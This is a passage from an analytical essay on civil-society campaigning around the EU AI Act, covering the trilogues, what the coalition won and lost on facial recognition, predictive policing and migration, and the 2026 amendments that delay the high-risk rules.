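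Chander was much less happy about migration. Parliament had not banned discriminatory profiling of migrants or AI that helps border guards carry out pushbacks, and she said in EUbusiness' *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023) that the EU was creating "a two-tiered AI regulation". She also regretted that Parliament had refused to let public interest organisations bring complaints, which she thought would have helped the most marginalised people in particular. Her ally Alyna Smith of PICUM was less critical, and later told the European AI & Society Fund that she was proud of Parliament's position because it reflected many of the group's demands on migration. Parliament had, for instance, agreed to ban emotion recognition at borders.

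On 12 July 2023, as the trilogues got under way, 150 organisations published a new statement. EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023) lists three aims in place of the earlier nine demands: to give affected people ways to challenge AI, to limit surveillance by police, migration and security authorities, and to resist lobbying by large technology companies. Accessibility still appears under the first aim, but EDRi's summary does not mention environmental reporting or technical standards.

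In *All eyes on EU*, an op-ed published the same day, Chander (2023) explained the dispute over lobbying. Companies wanted an extra test for the uses listed in Annex III, under which the provider would decide whether its system was "significant" enough for the rules to apply. Chander warned that this would compromise the entire law, because companies have a financial interest in a lower classification. Most providers were already going to check their own compliance, and the test would also let them decide whether they had to comply at all. The companies were right that some systems pose little danger, such as a program that merely sorts welfare files by date, but lawmakers could write narrow exceptions for these without leaving the judgement to the seller.

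In the same article, Chander challenged governments that wanted to use AI to help find missing children. She asked who is safer "when the state is more able to watch us", and called for bans and for public oversight of how police and immigration authorities use AI. She didn't say whether she would accept AI searches for a missing child under strict conditions, the hardest case for a ban without exceptions.

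The coalition had less access at this stage than it had earlier in Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying and had signed the migration letter, found that 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. *Beyond Code* (2024), a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, identified technical discussions and the dominance of private companies as major barriers for campaign groups. EDRi's *Packed with loopholes* describes the Council's work and the trilogues as especially closed to groups making rights-based arguments.

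In October 2023, the European AI & Society Fund urged funders to support civil society groups through the trilogues, so that negotiators would not weaken what the groups had won in Parliament. In September, another alliance of more than 60 organisations signed a letter against a blanket exemption for national security, according to the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), which coordinated the letter with others.

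Palmiotto (2024), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, traced the law through each stage of the negotiations and found that Parliament strengthened the law's protection of fundamental rights overall. But the Council had the most decisive influence on law enforcement, migration and national security, because governments did not want to give up authority to the EU. The two bans Chander had put first therefore depended on the institution her coalition found hardest to reach.

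## What did she and the coalition say of the final law, and what had they won?

Chander was disappointed with the law. Negotiators reached their deal on 8 December 2023 after more than 36 hours of talks, and EDRi published her reaction the next day in *EU AI Act* (2023). She said the deal had "some limited gains for human rights" but would be "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". She also thought governments had at least been forced to admit how much authorities use AI for mass surveillance and racial profiling. In an often-quoted line from the same press release, Ella Jakubowska said it was "hard to be excited" about a law that took steps to legalise live facial recognition in public. Chander's title in the release is still senior policy adviser, so she left EDRi only after the deal.

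She seems to have said much less in her own name about the final text, which Parliament approved in March 2024. Equinox signed a statement on migration that month. The coalition published its detailed assessment on 3 April. Aszódi and ten others wrote it, and Chander was not listed as a contributor. In June she spoke for Equinox on a panel called "We're not done yet", about organising around the Act's implementation.

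She was harsher early in 2025, when she told Investigate Europe (2025) that the Act was "a pro-industry instrument" for speeding up Europe's AI market and putting public services online. Article 1 of the Act, reproduced with later amendments in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), offers some support for this, since it lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes. But it also lists a high level of protection for fundamental rights, and the bans in Article 5 would make little sense in a law written only for industry.

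### Demands and results

The table compares the coalition's main demands with the law, using the April analysis and the text of the Act.

| What the coalition wanted | What the Act contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility for disabled people in all AI systems | A duty for high-risk systems only | Partly won |
| Impact assessments by all deployers of high-risk systems | A duty for public bodies and some private deployers | Partly won |
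| Public registration by all deployers of high-risk systems | Public authorities register, but private deployers do not, and police and migration entries are secret | Partly won |
| Complaints, explanations and help from public interest organisations | Rights to complain and to get an explanation, but no right to representation | Partly won |
| A ban on live facial recognition in public, for police and companies | A ban for police only, with three exceptions | Partly won |
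| A ban on retrospective facial recognition in public | No ban | Lost |
| A ban on emotion recognition | A ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly won |
| A ban on predictive policing | A ban on some predictions about individuals | Mostly lost |
| Bans on lie detectors and discriminatory profiling in migration | No such bans | Lost |
| An end to the exemption for EU migration databases | Compliance from 2030 | Partly won |
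| No blanket exemption for national security | An exemption for systems used exclusively for national security | Lost |
| No filter that lets providers judge their own risk | A filter, with a duty to register the reasons | Lost |

The April analysis understates the Act's protections on two points. It says the Act bans biometric categorisation only at work and in education, but Article 5 bans systems that infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data in any setting, with a wide exception for the police. The analysis also says that public interest organisations cannot complain to the authorities. Article 85 lets any natural or legal person complain if they have grounds to think someone has broken the rules, which on its face includes an organisation.

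The law's impact assessment is weaker than the one the coalition proposed. A welfare office has to list the risks its system poses to people and say what it will do if they materialise, but according to Aszódi and the other contributors, it has no explicit duty to decide whether those risks are acceptable or to prevent them. At the last stage, negotiators also removed a requirement to consult affected people and civil society. An office could therefore record a serious risk of discrimination and still use the system.

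The rules on live facial recognition are stricter than the coalition's summary suggests. Police may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority must authorise each use beforehand, except in urgent cases, when police can start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the technology for any of these purposes. Governments had put the case of a missing child to Chander in 2023, and lawmakers sided with them on it but added conditions.

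Retrospective facial recognition is a clearer defeat. In December EDRi understood that police could use it only to search for suspects in serious crimes. By April the coalition thought that suspicion of any crime might be enough. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told WIRED, in a comment included in the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, that a live system can identify someone in a train station now, while old footage can show that the same person went to the station, a bank and a supermarket yesterday.

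The ban on predictive policing stops police from using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Police may still use AI to support an officer's assessment of a suspect when verifiable facts already link that person to a crime. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, so police can keep using the Dutch Crime Anticipation System, one of the tools Chander had criticised. Fair Trials called the ban significantly weaker than the one Parliament had voted for in June 2023.

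The filter also stayed in the final law, although Parliament's legal service had warned in a document obtained by Investigate Europe that it left "a high level of subjectivity" to companies. Article 6 limits their discretion, because a system in Annex III that profiles people always counts as high-risk. That covers many of the systems Chander worried about, including most software that scores individual benefit claimants, so her warning that the filter would compromise the entire law was too strong.

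### A separate regime for police and borders

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition published *A dangerous precedent*, its statement on the Act, after Parliament's vote on 13 March 2024. The signatories included EDRi, Equinox, Access Now and PICUM. They accepted that the Act took positive steps in other areas, but argued that it created a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities, with weaker safeguards for the people most exposed to surveillance.

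Suppose a welfare office and a border agency each use a high-risk system to score applicants. Both have to assess how their systems affect fundamental rights. The welfare office enters its system in a public database with a summary of the assessment, so a rejected claimant or a journalist can find out that the system exists. The border agency enters fewer details in a section the public cannot see. If a provider decides that its product isn't high-risk, it normally has to register its reasons publicly, but not when it sells to police or migration authorities.

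The Act also places fewer limits on some migration technology. Lie detectors at borders remain legal, because the ban on emotion recognition covers only work and education. Fingerprint scanners and forecasts used to stop people from reaching Europe aren't on the high-risk list, so the duties for high-risk systems don't apply to them. Providers in the EU can export systems that the Act bans within the EU.

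The charge of a separate regime is fair about transparency, which matters because someone who doesn't know that a system scored her is unlikely to challenge the score. But the signatories exaggerated when they said that the exemptions "codify impunity", since police and border agencies still have to follow the rules on human oversight and impact assessments when they use high-risk systems.

The national security exemption comes closest to what they feared, because it removes the Act's safeguards completely. Jakubowska told Computer Weekly that it was a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The exemption applies only to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a camera network that police also use against shoplifters should still fall under the Act. But the coalition worried that no clear national procedure exists for checking a government's claim that national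 security is at stake.

### How much did the coalition cause?

Coalition members claimed credit for two of the gains, writing in April 2024 that they had "successfully convinced" the EU institutions of the need for impact assessments and had persuaded them to put transparency duties on deployers. AlgorithmWatch, which was part of the coalition, had already credited civil society with both in December. Both accounts therefore come from groups describing their own success.

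The timing supports the claim about impact assessments. Neither the Commission's draft nor the first report by Parliament's lead committees required them, but Parliament later voted for them, and a reduced version survived the trilogue. The coalition can reasonably claim to have helped put the idea on the agenda, but not to have secured it alone, because members of Parliament had to adopt it and defend it against governments.

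Its claim about registration is weaker. The coalition had asked for public authorities to register their systems, and the committees had already proposed this five months later, in April 2022. The coalition then pressed the committees to include private deployers, but failed. On this point the final law went no further than the 2022 proposal, and it added secrecy for the police.

Police forces were lobbying too. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* quotes a document about the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers. According to the document, the board's lobbying had "triggered important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and on whether police must publish which AI systems they use. This is also a group's account of its own success, and governments may have wanted the same changes anyway. But the police got an exception to the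 publication requirement, and the Council got most of what it wanted on biometrics.

Industry's influence is easiest to see in the filter, which the coalition blamed on heavy lobbying. In *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, the Fortune journalist David Meyer (2023) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, welcomed the filter. But the association also complained that the Act's "stringent obligations" would slow innovation and drive companies out of Europe, so the law wasn't simply what industry wanted.

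The coalition had the most success with duties that placed little burden on interior ministries. Governments accepted impact assessments and registration once police and migration authorities could keep theirs secret, but they resisted Chander's two priority bans much harder.

### The case for the compromise

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, defended the deal, saying that the work had been "long and intense, but the effort was worth it". Commissioner Thierry Breton (2023), in *The European AI Act is here!*, praised EU leaders for their commitment to "find the right balance in the general European interest". He also described the rule on facial recognition as a full ban with only three exceptions. Access Now replied in *What’s not in the EU AI Act deal* that such a ban was "a guidebook on how to use a technology" that had no place in a democracy.

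Governments gave more specific reasons in private, according to more than 100 documents that Investigate Europe obtained from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. In October 2023 the Spanish ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement", and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland later opposed a complete ban. France wanted police to be able to use visible signs of religion or politics, such as a badge, to search for people who were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. France also warned that companies might move to places where fundamental rights played no role.

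Denmark argued that a ban should be proportionate and apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. Chander could have accepted that test and still demanded a ban, because she thought predictive policing would discriminate however well it worked. So she and Denmark disagreed about whether safeguards can remove the risk. Spain argued that the tools were useful, but the quoted minutes contain no evidence of how many crimes they prevent.

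The Dutch digital rights lawyer Anton Ekker told Investigate Europe that an exemption in the Act doesn't make a practice legal, because national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights. The EU's highest court has also read national security exceptions narrowly in cases about telecommunications data. But Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel pointed out that oversight usually begins after someone's rights have been violated, and that the people affected often lack the power to complain or don't trust the authorities to listen. Ekker is right about the law, but a court can protect people only if someone brings a case, and secrecy about police systems makes that harder.

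### The Act in force, and Chander's later view

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Six months later, in *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality*, Rodelli and Chander (2025) pointed to Hungary's decision to legalise facial recognition at Pride marches and to Austria's use of it to track climate activists. They wrote that European legislators had "ratified" such abuses through the loopholes in the Act.

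That is doubtful for live facial recognition in Hungary. The Act's three exceptions cover certain serious crimes, threats to life and searches for missing people, and taking part in a march seems to fit none of them. Police also can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, because the definition of live identification includes short delays. But the ban does not apply if they identify marchers later from recordings. Hungary is therefore a better example of the gap the coalition saw in the rules on retrospective use than of lawmakers approving what Hungary did.

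By this time Chander had become more sceptical of working within the Act. She and Rodelli argued that it had tried to combine two irreconcilable aims, limiting harmful AI and making Europe an AI superpower, and that the second was prevailing. "This is not a fight for the best version of the AI Act," they wrote. They objected to the Commission's plans to spend more on defence and borders while cutting social programmes, and wanted public money spent on care instead. Yet they still called for stronger bans on mass surveillance and urged readers to defend "hard-won protections".

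The pressure to loosen the Act soon led to amendments, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 (Fathallah, *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*, 2026). Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

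| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay affects most of what the coalition won. Impact assessments, deployer registration and accessibility duties are tied to the high-risk rules, so a welfare office using a system listed in Annex III has until December 2027 to prepare. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries' slowness in setting up the bodies that supervise the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, supports the first reason. It records that the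 standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had come out.

Enforcement has also started in stages. The rules on penalties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement of the provisions already in force began a year later. National supervision was still incomplete when lawmakers wrote the amendments. In any country where no authority is ready to act on a complaint, the ban goes unenforced.

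The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, was also unhappy with the amendments. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she called them more cosmetic than real and said the EU had only given itself more time. Chander thought the Act should demand more of the authorities that use these systems, and the delay doesn't settle that disagreement either.

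The amendments extended the bans to AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, but added nothing on policing or migration. They also let many more providers and deployers, under strict conditions, use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. This could help a city discover, as Amsterdam did, that its welfare model treats migrants unfairly. It also allows more of the kind of technical correction that Chander thought could never make predictive policing acceptable.
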